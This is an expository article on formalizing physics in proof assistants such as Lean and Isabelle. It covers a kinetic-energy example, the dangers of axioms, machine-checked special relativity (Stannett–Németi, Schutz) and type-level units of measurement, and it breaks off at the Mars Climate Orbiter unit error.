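# Formalizing physics in Lean, Isabelle and other proof assistants

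## What a proof assistant checks when the subject is physics

Formalizing a physical theory means rewriting its definitions, assumptions and derivations in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A program that does this checking is called a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover; examples include Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light. Engineers use them to verify compilers and the arithmetic inside processors. Mathematicians have used them to check proofs of the four-colour theorem and of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Physicists began using them later and in smaller numbers. Over a little more than a decade, they have formalized pieces of optics, special relativity, thermodynamics and quantum information, mostly in separate projects, though some of that work is now in Physlib, a shared Lean library.

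The reliability of a derivation on paper depends on the people who check it, and checking is slow. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, point out that an AI system can now produce in minutes an argument that may take an expert days to scrutinize. A proof assistant does part of this checking, though a smaller part in physics than in mathematics.

### Types, proofs and the kernel

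*A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics* (Tooby-Smith, 2025) compares a proof assistant to Python and LaTeX. Physicists can use it to write functions that run, as in Python, and to write definitions, theorems and proofs, as in LaTeX. Unlike LaTeX, it checks whether the proofs are correct. Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica calculate and manipulate symbols very well, but they cannot express every mathematical structure or prove theorems about it.

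Lean checks proofs by checking types. A type is a kind of mathematical object, and a term is an object of that kind, so the line `m : ℝ` declares that m is a real number. New types can be built from old ones. For example, `A → B` is the type of functions from A to B, and a "structure" bundles several pieces of data under one name. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition is also a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. A term `h : 0 < m` is a proof that m is positive, and a proof that P implies Q is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof is therefore correct if its term has the type its author claims, which a machine can check without understanding the subject.

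Few people write such terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that apply a known result, simplify an expression or split a goal into smaller ones, while Lean displays the hypotheses at hand and the goal still open. The tactics end by producing a proof term, and the kernel, a small fixed program at the core of the proof assistant, checks it. The origin of the proof makes no difference at this point. A student, a search procedure or a language model may have found it. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, puts the kernel at a few thousand lines of code and describes a statement that it accepts as correct relative to its inputs: the logical axioms built into Lean, plus whatever further axioms the author declares. (Kernels can have bugs of their own; after two bouts of them in August 2026 Lean began to ship with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs, according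 to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.)

Stating Newton's laws requires the real numbers, which Lean users can take from Mathlib, the community library of formalized mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) estimates that Mathlib also covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a substantial part of graduate school. On 24 September 2026 it held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors. Lean checks the proofs, and human reviewers examine each contribution for generality and fit, which is why physics projects tend to trust Mathlib. It still has gaps. Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), who formalized much of a standard quantum computing textbook in *AxQM*, reached an exercise whose hint invokes Schauder's fixed-point theorem. Mathlib lacked that theorem, so they had to find another proof.

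### A particle with positive mass

Krippendorf and his co-authors work through an example small enough to show every part of the process, starting with a particle moving along a line.

```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The first two fields hold numbers. The third, `mass_pos`, holds a proof that the mass is greater than zero. To define a particle of mass 2 and velocity −3, a user must supply the two numbers and a proof that 2 is positive. A particle of mass −2 cannot be defined, because there is no proof that −2 is positive. Since every particle includes a proof that its mass is positive, later theorems about particles do not have to repeat that assumption.

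The next definition is the usual formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the velocity. The word `noncomputable` only means that Lean will not generate runnable code for this arithmetic on exact real numbers.

```
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=
  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2
```

The theorem is that this quantity is never negative.

```
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) :
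    0 ≤ kineticEnergy p := by
  unfold kineticEnergy
  have hm := p.mass_pos
  positivity
```

The initial goal is `0 ≤ kineticEnergy p`. The tactic `unfold` replaces `kineticEnergy` with its formula. The next line adds the particle's proof of positive mass to the available hypotheses as `hm`. Then `positivity` proves the goal, because one half is positive, the mass is positive by `hm`, and the square of a real number is nonnegative, so their product is nonnegative. The kernel checks the resulting term against the stated theorem. Without the field `mass_pos`, the theorem would be false, since a mass of −1 and a velocity of 1 give an energy of −½, and no sequence of tactics could produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

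Krippendorf and colleagues use this example to separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the model is appropriate for the real system. The kernel's check settles the first question completely but has no bearing on the other two.

To see how little the code contains of the intended physics, change the names. Call the mass a stiffness and the velocity an extension, and the same lines become a theorem about the energy stored in a stretched spring, ½kx². The kernel's work is identical in both cases. `mass` and `velocity` are bare real numbers with no unit attached, and only the names and the documentation connect them to anything that moves. The formula for the energy is a definition too, so Lean accepts it without argument, as it would have accepted a version with the factor of one half left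 out. (The theorem would still hold.)

Reviewers therefore need other evidence that a definition is right. Krippendorf and his co-authors recommend proving the relations, special cases and limits that ought to characterize it, much as programmers use unit tests. For kinetic energy, an obvious test is whether its rate of change equals force times velocity when the particle obeys Newton's second law. A definition that omits the one half fails this test by a factor of two. Each further theorem that uses the definition and comes out as expected makes an accidental success less likely, but even many such theorems don't guarantee that the definition is right.

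Whether the formula fits nature is a separate question. The `Particle` structure allows velocities greater than the speed of light. At six tenths of the speed of light, relativity gives a kinetic energy of 0.25 mc², while the formula in the code gives 0.18 mc², which is 28 per cent too low. The theorem is still true of objects of the type `Particle`, but an electron at that speed does not behave like one. Physicists learned this from experiments and a better theory, and they could not have learned it by working only inside the proof assistant.

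Mathematics also has the second of these difficulties. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and leaves the latter to people. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Two lines of code define what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false, but it still compiles as a statement. Nobody will ever get a proof of it past the kernel, which at least gives some warning of the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak gives no such warning. In the extreme case it is vacuous, meaning that it is true by definition and lacks the content its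 name suggests.

### Assuming a law of nature

Physics needs premises that mathematics does not supply, and in Lean these can be written as hypotheses or axioms. A hypothesis is a condition written into one theorem (or into a structure, like the positive mass above). For example, *if* the particle obeys Newton's second law with this force, *then* its energy is constant. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof and that any later theorem can use.

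An axiom looks like the more natural choice for a law of nature, but it is much more dangerous. The *Axioms* chapter of The Lean Language Reference uses a false axiom to prove that 2 = 5 in two lines. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every proposition, and Lean cannot check that a new axiom is consistent with the existing ones.

In physics, a contradiction can arise from combining laws that each appear in respectable textbooks. Suppose one file declares as an axiom that velocities add, so that a body with velocity w in one frame has velocity w + v in another, for any relative velocity v. Suppose another file declares as an axiom that light has the same speed c in every frame. A third file that imports both can derive c + v = c, hence v = 0 for every v, hence 1 = 0. It can then prove that every particle has negative kinetic energy, and the kernel will accept the proof. If the two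 laws were written as hypotheses instead, a theorem that assumed both would be useless, since no situation satisfies them together, but other theorems would be unaffected. Some contradictions are harder to see. The manual gives the example of parametricity, a reasoning principle that is sound and powerful in some programming languages but contradicts Lean's standard axioms, which takes a carefully built counterexample to show.

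Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those it inherits through other theorems. For ordinary mathematics, the list contains at most three axioms: a form of the axiom of choice, the principle that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule for quotients. Any other axiom on the list is worth questioning.

Douglas builds a method on this accounting and applies it to the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact description of the low-energy behaviour of a certain supersymmetric gauge theory. Physicists trust the solution thoroughly but cannot derive it rigorously from first principles. Douglas expresses its physical content as eight named conditions included in the statements of theorems, and reserves Lean's axiom command for classical mathematics that no one has yet formalized in Lean. A reader can therefore find the physics in a theorem's statement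 and the unformalized mathematics in the output of `#print axioms`. This seems the right division, and Krippendorf and colleagues likewise discourage using axioms for physical assumptions.

Hypotheses can also contradict one another or describe nothing, and then the theorem is true only because no object satisfies them. For the particle, one example with mass 1 and velocity 0 rules this out. For an interacting quantum field theory in four dimensions, constructing one example that meets the conditions can amount to solving a large part of a Millennium Prize problem.

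### Why physics is harder than mathematics

A mathematician who formalizes a theorem usually starts from a text already divided into definitions, statements and proofs. Physics papers mix these with approximations and interpretation, and rely on the reader's training to fill in much that is unstated. For example, some texts on relativity give the square of a particle's four-momentum as m²c² and others as −m²c². Both are correct because they follow opposite sign conventions, which an author may state much earlier or not at all. Readers adjust without noticing, but a formal library cannot mix the two conventions.

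Formalization sometimes shows that a familiar phrase is imprecise. Textbooks on Seiberg–Witten theory describe a symmetry that acts on the theory's space of vacuum states. Douglas first encoded it with the order this phrase suggests, which is four in the simplest case, but the attempt to verify the condition failed. The symmetry multiplies a field φ by i, so four applications are needed to restore φ. But the coordinate on the space of vacua is proportional to φ², which only changes sign, so two applications restore it. No physicist would have made a calculation error because of this, but nothing could satisfy the formal condition as first written.

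Approximations cause more trouble. Dropping a term from an equation is easy to formalize, as Tooby-Smith notes, because one can add the hypothesis that its coefficient is zero, whether or not anyone can justify it. Informal uses of "approximately equal" are harder because, unlike equality, the relation isn't transitive. A physicist may replace 800 by 1000, and 1200 by 1000, but refuse to replace 1200 by 800. The solution is to state a tolerance and add up the errors. For the kinetic energy, one could prove that below a tenth of the speed of light the Newtonian formula differs from the relativistic one by less than one per cent. This is a better theorem than the original, but it requires information that physicists seldom write down.

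Whoever formalizes a theory must also choose how to describe it. Electromagnetism can start from electric and magnetic fields or from potentials, and one can treat these as smooth functions, as distributions (which can represent a charge concentrated at a point) or as geometric objects called connections. Each choice makes some results easy to state and others awkward. Showing that two descriptions agree, and under what conditions, requires proving further theorems.

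Yin and colleagues attribute much of this to a structural difference between the subjects. Mathematicians write about mathematical objects, whereas physicists write about both physical objects and the mathematics that models them, often interchangeably, and no proof assistant can check the step from one to the other, even in principle. They use the standard theory of superconductivity to show how to work within this limit. The theory assumes an effective attraction between electrons and considers only a simplified class of states. Both steps are physical judgments with only partial justification, but once they are accepted, the energy gap and the temperature at which superconductivity sets in follow with full mathematical rigour.

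A theory that lacks a rigorous foundation may still be possible to formalize. Tooby-Smith argues that a piece of physics needs only a mathematically well-defined formulation, which is a weaker requirement than rigorous justification. The path integral of quantum field theory has no rigorous definition in general, but the steps physicists take from a Lagrangian to a scattering amplitude are definite enough to write in code. A formalization can start from the equations or assumptions a calculation uses, and its results are conditional on them.

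Some proposals for provably safe AI would rely heavily on conditional results like this. They call for a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a proof from that model that the system will do no serious harm. Like the theorem about kinetic energy, such a proof would show that a quantity stays within a bound for everything that meets certain conditions. A kernel could confirm that the bound follows from the conditions. Someone would still have to establish that the formal quantity captures the harm people care about, and that the actual machine and its surroundings meet the conditions and will continue to meet them. It is unclear whether a physical theory can be stated with conditions weak enough to hold outside the laboratory but strong enough to prove anything about safety.

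## Special relativity from axioms in Isabelle

Special relativity is a natural early candidate for formalization because Einstein derived it from two principles. The laws of nature are the same for every inertial observer (one who does not accelerate), and light travels at the same speed whether or not its source is moving. To make these principles precise enough for a proof assistant, someone has to define what an observer is, what kind of number a speed is, and what it means for two observers to describe the same event. Two groups working in Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle based on higher-order logic, made very different choices. One started from observers who carry coordinate systems, and the other from events and the paths of particles, with no numbers.

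The first project grew out of work in Budapest, where Hajnal Andréka, István Németi and their colleagues had axiomatized several versions of relativity in first-order logic. First-order formulas can quantify over individual things, such as bodies and numbers, but not over sets of them. According to *Groups of Worldview Transformations Implied by Isotropy of Space* (2020), a later paper from the same school, this restriction helps to expose hidden assumptions and makes it possible to check the results by machine.

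Stannett and Németi (2013), in *Using Isabelle/HOL to verify first-order relativity theory*, proved that no inertial observer travels faster than light. Hardly anyone doubts this theorem, which they chose as a first step towards machine-checked foundations for a claim that is hard to judge by intuition. Some physicists and logicians argue that a computer sent along a suitable path near a rotating black hole could solve the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this. The proof went into the Archive of Formal Proofs, the refereed online collection of Isabelle developments. Nipkow welcomed it as the archive's first entry in mathematical physics in a mailing-list announcement, *No Faster-Than-Light Observers*.

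### Observers, photons and coordinates

The theory has two sorts of things, quantities and bodies. Quantities are the numbers used as coordinates and speeds. They form an ordered field, so one can add, multiply, divide and compare them. The real numbers are an ordered field, but so are the rationals, and no set of first-order axioms can single out the reals. Some rationals, such as 2, have no rational square root, so a separate axiom, AxEuclidean, supplies square roots. Bodies can be photons or inertial observers. A point is a list of four quantities, (t, x, y, z).

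The basic relation is "m sees k at e", written `W m k e` in the code. It holds when observer m assigns the coordinates e to a place and time at which body k is present, whether or not light from k reaches m. The worldview transformation converts one observer's coordinates into another's.

Write space²(x, y) for the squared spatial distance between two points and time²(x, y) for the squared difference of their times. For all inertial observers m and k, the four axioms are then:

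- AxPh, on photons. There is a speed c > 0 such that a photon can pass through two points exactly when their separation fits that speed: (∃ photon p. W m p x ∧ W m p y) ⟺ space²(x, y) = c² · time²(x, y).
- AxEv, on events. Bodies that meet for one observer meet for all. For every x there is a y such that, for every body b, W m b x ⟺ W k b y.
- AxSelf, on self-observation. Observers consider themselves to be at rest at their own spatial origin: W m m x ⟹ x = (t, 0, 0, 0) for some t.
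- AxSym, on units of length. Suppose two events have coordinates x and y for m, and x′ and y′ for k. If both observers judge the events simultaneous, they agree on the distance: space²(x, y) = space²(x′, y′).

Under AxPh, each observer m measures a speed of light, which the code writes as `c m` because it may differ between observers. The axioms include the principle of relativity implicitly, by imposing the same four conditions on every inertial observer.

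### Why nobody outruns light

Suppose that m sees k at two different points e and f. The theorem is that

space²(e, f) ≤ c² · time²(e, f).

With time in years and distance in light-years, c = 1. Let e be (0, 0, 0, 0). The inequality holds if f is (5, 3, 0, 0), where k has covered three light-years in five years and 9 ≤ 25, but fails if f is (3, 5, 0, 0), where k has covered five light-years in three years and 25 > 9. The inequality allows k to move at exactly the speed of light, but a photon could then travel with k from e to f, and k would see it standing still, contrary to AxPh.

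Stannett (2012), in *Theory SpecRel*, marks five stages in the proof, which can be followed using the forbidden pair of points. The first stage is to assume, for contradiction, that m sees k at both e = (0, 0, 0, 0) and f = (3, 5, 0, 0). The second is to draw m's light cone at e, the set of points that light could travel to or from e: x² + y² + z² = t². f lies outside this cone.

In the third stage, Stannett finds a plane that contains f and touches the cone along a single line through e. Here that line can be eg, where g = (5, 3, 4, 0) is on the cone because 9 + 16 = 25. The plane is then the one through e, f and g. It is useful because every light ray in it is parallel to eg.

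The fourth stage moves to k's coordinates. By AxSelf, e and f lie on k's time axis. The point g cannot also lie there, because the three points would then be collinear for k and therefore for m, but they are not collinear for m.

Suppose k sends a flash of light from e in the direction of g. A mirror at the right distance will return the flash to k at f. If k's clock reads 0 years at e and 2 years at f, the mirror should be one light-year away. Call the reflection point z. It lies on the line eg, and a light ray joins it to f. Both facts also hold in m's coordinates. But the ray from z to f lies in the special plane, so it must be parallel to eg. This is impossible, because the two lines are distinct and meet at z. The contradiction completes the fifth stage and the proof.

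Every point on the line eg has the form (5s, 3s, 4s, 0). Its squared distance from f is 25s² − 30s + 25, and its squared time difference from f is 25s² − 30s + 9. These differ by 16 for every s, so in m's coordinates no mirror on that line could send the light back to k at f.

The argument needs at least two dimensions of space, since g has to lie to one side of k's direction of travel. With a single spatial dimension the theorem is false. *Faster than light motion does not imply time travel* treats it as well known that faster-than-light observers are then compatible with special relativity, because no geometric difference separates the inside of the light cone from the outside. (Exchanging the t and x coordinates turns every light ray into a light ray and the forbidden (3, 5) into the harmless (5, 3).)

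### What the proof used

A machine-checked proof lists the facts on which each step depends, so readers can see which assumptions it uses. Of the four axioms, the script for this theorem cites only AxSelf. The speed of light enters through three further axioms that Stannett added, AxLines, AxPlanes and AxCones, under which the worldview transformation carries lines to lines, planes to planes and light cones to light cones. The fourth and fifth stages rely on AxLines and AxCones.

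A comment in the 2012 file says that these properties are assumed "for now". *Using Isabelle to verify special relativity, with application to hypercomputation theory* (Stannett and Németi, 2018), a preprint of the same work, adds that they can be proved. This is easy for cones, because if m sees one photon at both x and y, then k sees the same photon at the two transformed points, and AxPh applies to k as well. Lines take more work, because only light rays carry over so directly, and slower lines have to be reconstructed from them. The archive's current text, *No Faster-Than-Light Observers* (Stannett, 2026), still assumes all three properties. Isabelle has therefore checked the speed limit only by assuming that lines and cones are preserved, while the Budapest group proves it on paper from the four axioms alone.

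Much of the rest is geometry. The file on vectors, lines, planes and cones has about 830 lines, compared with about 340 in the file with the proof. Stannett and Németi report that describing this geometry took them the most time. They too assumed some of it, taking the properties of tangent planes and the existence of the point z as axioms.

Several of these axioms, as coded, contradict one another. The clearest case is AxSym, which uses two variables, `e` and `f`, whose names suggest events but whose type is `Body`. The axiom therefore doesn't require m and k to describe the same moment in each body's history. Suppose m and k are the same observer, and the two bodies are photons that leave the origin in opposite directions. The photons are together at time 0 and a distance 2c apart at time 1. The axiom makes these distances equal, so 0 = 4c², which contradicts c being positive.

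A second contradiction comes from the definition of a body. The code represents a body as a record with two true-or-false entries, one for being a photon and one for being an inertial observer. Records with the same entries are the same record, so the theory contains exactly four bodies, two of which are photons. Stannett and Németi discuss the "four types of body" that this seems to allow, and argue that nothing can be both photon and observer, but in Isabelle these are four individuals, not types. AxPh requires a photon at every point of spacetime (take x = y), including three successive moments at one place. With only two photons available, one of them must be at that place at two of those moments, so it is standing still.

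One of the axioms about tangent planes has a gap too, because it doesn't require the plane to touch the cone somewhere other than its tip. Applied at the tip, the axiom implies that every point of spacetime lies on the cone.

Stannett attached the assumptions to a class, which works like a set of hypotheses, so their inconsistency does not affect the rest of Isabelle. But because nothing satisfies them, the theorem in the archive is vacuous, and Isabelle would also accept a proof from the same assumptions that observers do outrun light. The repairs look small, since the proof never uses AxSym or AxPh and applies the tangent-plane axiom only at g, away from the tip. The argument with the mirror is sound either way. Still, someone would have to correct the definitions, rerun the proof and give an example in which all the assumptions hold.

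### The extension to general relativity

In general relativity, gravity can bend an observer's coordinates, so straight lines need not stay straight. In *No Faster-Than-Light Observers (GenRel)*, an entry that first appeared in 2023, Stannett, Higgins and colleagues (2025) therefore make a weaker assumption. Under their axiom AxDiff, the transformation between two observers' coordinates is approximately an invertible linear map followed by a shift near any point where the transformation is defined. From this they prove that it takes tangent lines to tangent lines and light cones into light cones. These results are the local counterparts of what the special theory assumed, but they do not fill the gap in that theory, because its axioms include nothing about differentiability.

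The conclusion is also local, and slightly stronger. If m and k are both at a point x, m finds k moving strictly slower than light there. Stannett and colleagues deliberately left one ordinary mathematical fact, the triangle inequality, as an axiom to show that a researcher can postpone such proofs and concentrate on the physics.

This entry's light axiom is also faulty, in a different way. It is meant to govern photons passing through the observer's own position, but its formula ranges over all lines. For every line at light speed, it requires a photon that is at the observer's position and moving along that line, which is impossible if the line misses that position. It follows that no observer ever sees itself anywhere, so the theorem, which applies only where m sees itself, is vacuous. By the event axiom, any body that someone sees must also see itself, so nobody sees anything. The axioms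 are still consistent, because a universe in which nobody sees anything satisfies them all.

The file also contains an older wording of the axiom, which avoids the slip, and a remark that the two versions are equivalent in all relevant contexts. Restoring the older wording would not be enough, because bodies are again records with two entries, and two photons cannot provide a ray in every direction.

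### Events and paths without coordinates

In a 1997 monograph, John Schutz set out to axiomatize Minkowski spacetime, the four-dimensional setting of special relativity, as Hilbert had done for Euclidean geometry. In *Towards Formalising Schutz' Axioms for Minkowski Spacetime in Isabelle/HOL*, Schmoetten, Palmer and Fleuriot (2021) wrote all of Schutz's axioms in Isabelle and proved most of the results in his chapter on temporal order.

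Schutz leaves three notions undefined: a set of events, a set of paths, each of which is a set of events, and a relation [a b c], which holds when event b lies between a and c. One can picture a path as the whole history of a particle that moves freely and slower than light, though particles do not appear in the axioms. Of the fifteen axioms, six concern order, such as the rule that [a b c] implies [c b a], and seven concern events and paths, such as the rule that two distinct events share at most one path. The other two are axioms of symmetry and continuity.

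Spacetime differs from an ordinary plane in having pairs of events that no path connects, a difference the axioms of order do not capture. Given a path Q and an event b not on it, Schutz calls an event on Q unreachable from b if no path contains both. For example, let Q be the path of a clock at rest, and let b occur one light-second away when the clock reads zero. A path connects b to an event on Q only if travel between them is slower than light, so every event on Q from −1 to +1 second is unreachable from b.

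Axiom I5 requires at least two unreachable events in every such case. In Newtonian physics, which allows any finite speed, only the simultaneous event would be unreachable. In the Euclidean plane, every event would be reachable, since a line joins any two points. Requiring two unreachable events excludes both alternatives and introduces a speed limit without mentioning speed. Axioms I6 and I7 make the unreachable stretch connected and bounded.

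The two systems start from almost opposite assumptions. Stannett and Németi assume numbers, four coordinates, observers and the constancy of the speed of light. Schutz assumes none of these and has to derive them. Coordinates appear only near the end of his monograph, in a theorem that links the axioms to the usual model. He does assume a strong symmetry between paths, though, and his continuity axiom refers to infinite sequences of events, which takes it beyond first-order logic. Hoffman (2018), in *A logical treatment of special relativity, with and without faster-than-light observers*, uses only observers and signals as physical objects and has no field of quantities. Later projects start from the ready-made definitions of Physlib or from axioms for quantum fields. In Rocq, then called Coq, the closest work that Schmoetten and colleagues list concerns geometry, including Tarski's axioms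 for Euclidean space.

### Temporal order, and the repairs it needed

A physicist would take the results on temporal order for granted. If b lies between a and c, then a does not lie between b and c, and c does not lie between a and b. Every path contains infinitely many events. Any finite set of events on a path can be put in a single order, and Schmoetten and colleagues also proved this for whole paths, which Schutz had not done at that stage. The order has no direction because [a b c] and [c b a] are equivalent, so it does not yet distinguish past from future. Schmoetten and colleagues left out one theorem from the chapter, on continuity.

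Several of Schutz's arguments failed in Isabelle, the first in his Theorem 1. His axiom O4 is that, for distinct events a, b, c and d, if [a b c] and [b c d], then [a b d]. To show that [a b c] and [b c a] cannot both hold, Schutz applies O4 with d equal to a and gets [a b a], which another axiom forbids. But O4 requires a and d to be distinct, so the step is invalid. Schmoetten and colleagues removed that condition from the axiom.

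Theorem 5 includes the claim that no path contains every event. In the proof, Schutz argues that if some path Q did, it would be the only path, because two distinct events lie on at most one common path. This argument requires every other path to contain at least two events, which follows from axiom I5. Schutz's proof omits this step and does not cite I5, but the theorem still holds.

Axiom I6 needed an extra clause for chains of only two events, because "between" relates three. This became clear only when a later proof, of Theorem 13, could not be completed. Another of Schutz's proofs depends on an assumption he never states, that between any two events on a path there is a third. This is true of Minkowski spacetime, so assuming it adds no physical restriction. Schmoetten and colleagues confined it to a separate module, or locale, so that no other result could depend on it by accident.

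Some of the work was filling in steps that mathematicians usually omit. Schutz finishes one proof by saying that the remaining cases follow by cyclic interchange of the letters a, b and c. In Isabelle, Schmoetten and colleagues had to repeat the argument for each arrangement. The whole proof was still fewer than 150 lines, but they found that such repetition became disproportionate in later theorems.

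None of these corrections casts doubt on special relativity, or even on Schutz's overall result. A careful reader might find the errors, and most readers would repair them without noticing. But they show that an axiom's wording matters more than a theorem's, because a mistake in an axiom carries over into every later proof.

### Consistency and independence

A set of axioms is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Since nobody can inspect every possible proof, logicians usually show consistency by constructing a model, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. For Schutz's axioms, the model is ordinary Minkowski spacetime with real coordinates. This shows only relative consistency, meaning that if the axioms led to a contradiction, so would the theory of the real numbers.

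An axiom is independent if it does not follow from the others. Proving this also requires a model in which that axiom fails and the others hold. Schutz's axiom I4 fixes the number of dimensions, and he proved its independence with a spacetime that has only one dimension of space. For I1, which requires at least one event, he used the empty set. He began I4 with "if there are any events" so that the empty set would satisfy it.

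The independence of axioms can matter to physics as well as to tidiness. Stannett and Németi point out that if an axiom is not used to derive an observed result, the observation neither supports nor undermines that axiom. Hoffman applies this reasoning by asking which assumptions exclude faster-than-light observers, then weakening a set of axioms as little as possible to allow such observers.

Schutz proved in his book that his axioms are consistent, independent and categorical (all their models have the same structure). Schmoetten and colleagues checked none of these properties in Isabelle. Schutz's proofs also apply to the axioms as he worded them, so someone would have to test his models again with the corrected O4 and I6.

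Schmoetten and colleagues had placed I4 last so that anyone studying other dimensions could replace it. By thinking about models during the formalization, they found that it is the only axiom that excludes a universe with one event and no paths. Quite basic proofs depend on I4 for that reason alone, and a physicist who removed it would need another axiom to guarantee that at least one path exists.

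The first-order theory also has a model if its four axioms are read as Stannett and Németi explain them in words. The model uses real coordinates, treats every line at light speed as the history of a photon and every slower line as that of an observer, and relates the observers by the standard transformations of special relativity. It cannot be built from the code in the archive, which allows only two photons. In Isabelle, a user can declare that a particular structure belongs to a class or fits a locale, and must then prove each assumption for it. This check is optional, and neither project has carried it out.

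## Units of measurement as types

In Stannett and Németi's theory of relativity, times and distances belong to the same ordered field, so Isabelle would accept the sum of a time and a distance. For the same reason, the first section's theorem about a particle could also be read as a theorem about a spring. Physicists catch many such errors by dimensional analysis, which checks that both sides of an equation, and all the terms of a sum, have the same dimension. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, and a unit is a reference amount of that quantity, such as the metre or the second.

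A proof assistant can enforce this rule through types. If lengths and times have different types, and addition requires two arguments of the same type, then "one metre plus one second" is ill-formed rather than false, and Isabelle or Lean will reject it before anyone tries to prove anything about it. Types would also prevent the spring from being treated as a particle. Although ½mv² and ½kx² are both energies, the stiffness k is measured in newtons per metre, so it has a different type from the mass m.

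The most complete library of this kind is for Isabelle. Foster and Wolff (2023) describe it in *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL*. Its roughly 2,500 lines of definitions and proofs cover the international standards for quantities and for SI units. They intended it for specifying software-controlled machines, and a formal model of an autonomous underwater vehicle used an earlier version.

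### Seven exponents

The standards specify seven base dimensions: length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Every other dimension is a product of powers of these, so Foster and Wolff represent a dimension as a list of its seven integer exponents, in that order.

```
mass           [0, 1,  0, 0, 0, 0, 0]
acceleration   [1, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0]
force          [1, 1, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0]
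energy         [2, 1, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0]
```

Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Adding the first two rows gives the third, as Newton's second law requires. Adding the exponents of length, [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0], to the third row gives the fourth, because energy is force times distance. For a pure number such as π, all seven exponents are zero.

A quantity is a number paired with a dimension, which is a list of exponents of the base dimensions. Accelerating a 2 kg mass at 3 m/s² takes a force of 6 newtons, and that force acting over 5 metres transfers 30 joules. In each product, Isabelle multiplies the numbers and adds the lists. The definition of addition specifies a result only for quantities with equal lists. Functions in Isabelle must return something for every input, so at this level one metre plus one second still has a value, but it is unspecified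 and nobody can prove anything useful about it.

### Putting the dimension in the type

A proof assistant can reject the sum of a length and a time as a type error only if the dimension is part of the type. Foster and Wolff write the type of a quantity as N[D, S], where N is the kind of number, D the dimension and S the system of units. The metre has type ℝ[L, SI] and the second has type ℝ[T, SI]. Addition requires both arguments to have the same type, so Isabelle cannot assign a type to the sum of a metre and a second.

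A type in Isabelle cannot take a value, such as a list of integers, as a parameter. Lean allows this because it has dependent types. Foster and Wolff therefore create a new type for each base dimension, with a single element, that serves only as a label. Two type constructors form the product of two labels and the inverse of one. A function translates each label into a list of exponents, and the type N[D, S] consists of the quantities whose exponents match the list for D.

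Isabelle compares dimension types symbol by symbol, so it can treat two types for the same dimension as different. A speed multiplied by a time is a length, but its type is L·T⁻¹·T. Isabelle does not cancel T⁻¹ against T, so it treats this type as different from L. The order of the factors also matters. The library code in *A Sound Type System for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements* (Foster and Wolff, 2026) defines the type `Force` as L·M·T⁻² and the type `newton` as M·L·T⁻². Both describe the same dimension, but a term of one type does not have the other type.

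The library offers two ways to work around this. One is a looser form of equality, written ≅, which can compare quantities of different types. It holds when both their numbers and their lists of exponents are equal. For example, the library includes the theorem joule ≅ newton · metre. The left side has type M·L²·T⁻² and the right side M·L·T⁻²·L, but both have the number 1 and the list [2, 1, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0], which an automatic proof method checks by calculation.

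The other is a function, `dnorm`, that converts a quantity from one type to another with the same dimension. Isabelle works out the target type by adding up the exponents and writing the base dimensions in a fixed order, so L·T⁻¹·T becomes L. The program that does this is outside the kernel, but a bug in it could not produce a false theorem, because `dnorm` compares the source and target dimensions itself and returns zero if they differ. A drawback is that a coercion to the wrong dimension can produce zero metres instead of an error message. The library defines the light year by coercing the speed of light times a year to a length, and Foster and Wolff prove that the coerced and original quantities agree.

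### Converting between systems

Two lengths can still be in different units, so the type also includes the system of units. Foster and Wolff convert between two systems using seven positive rational factors, one for each base dimension. They raise each factor to the exponent of its dimension and multiply the results. For example, a yard is 0.9144 metres, so a cubic yard is 0.9144³, or about 0.7646, cubic metres.

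The same method converts the 30 joules above to the centimetre–gram–second system. The factors are 100 for length, 1,000 for mass and 1 for time. Energy has exponents 2, 1 and −2, so the combined factor is 100² × 1,000 × 1, or ten million, and 30 joules become 300 million ergs. Converting the force and the distance first gives the same answer, because 6 newtons are 600,000 dynes, 5 metres are 500 centimetres, and their product is 300 million ergs.

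A label for the system of units is useful even when two systems share unit names, because units with the same name may differ in size. The British imperial yard, as measured in 1895, was slightly shorter than the yard of exactly 0.9144 metres that several countries adopted in 1959. The imperial gallon is 277.421 cubic inches, while the American gallon is 231. Temperature is harder to handle because converting Fahrenheit to Celsius requires a shift as well as a scale factor. Foster and Wolff avoid the shift by using the Rankine scale in their imperial system. Its degrees are the same size as Fahrenheit's, but it starts at absolute zero.

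### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Checking dimensions could not have revealed the best-known unit error in engineering, which led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter as it was entering orbit on 23 September 1999. On the way to Mars, the spacecraft regularly fired its thrusters to take angular momentum out of its flywheels. Ground software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of these firings and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface documents required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds, which have the same dimensions.

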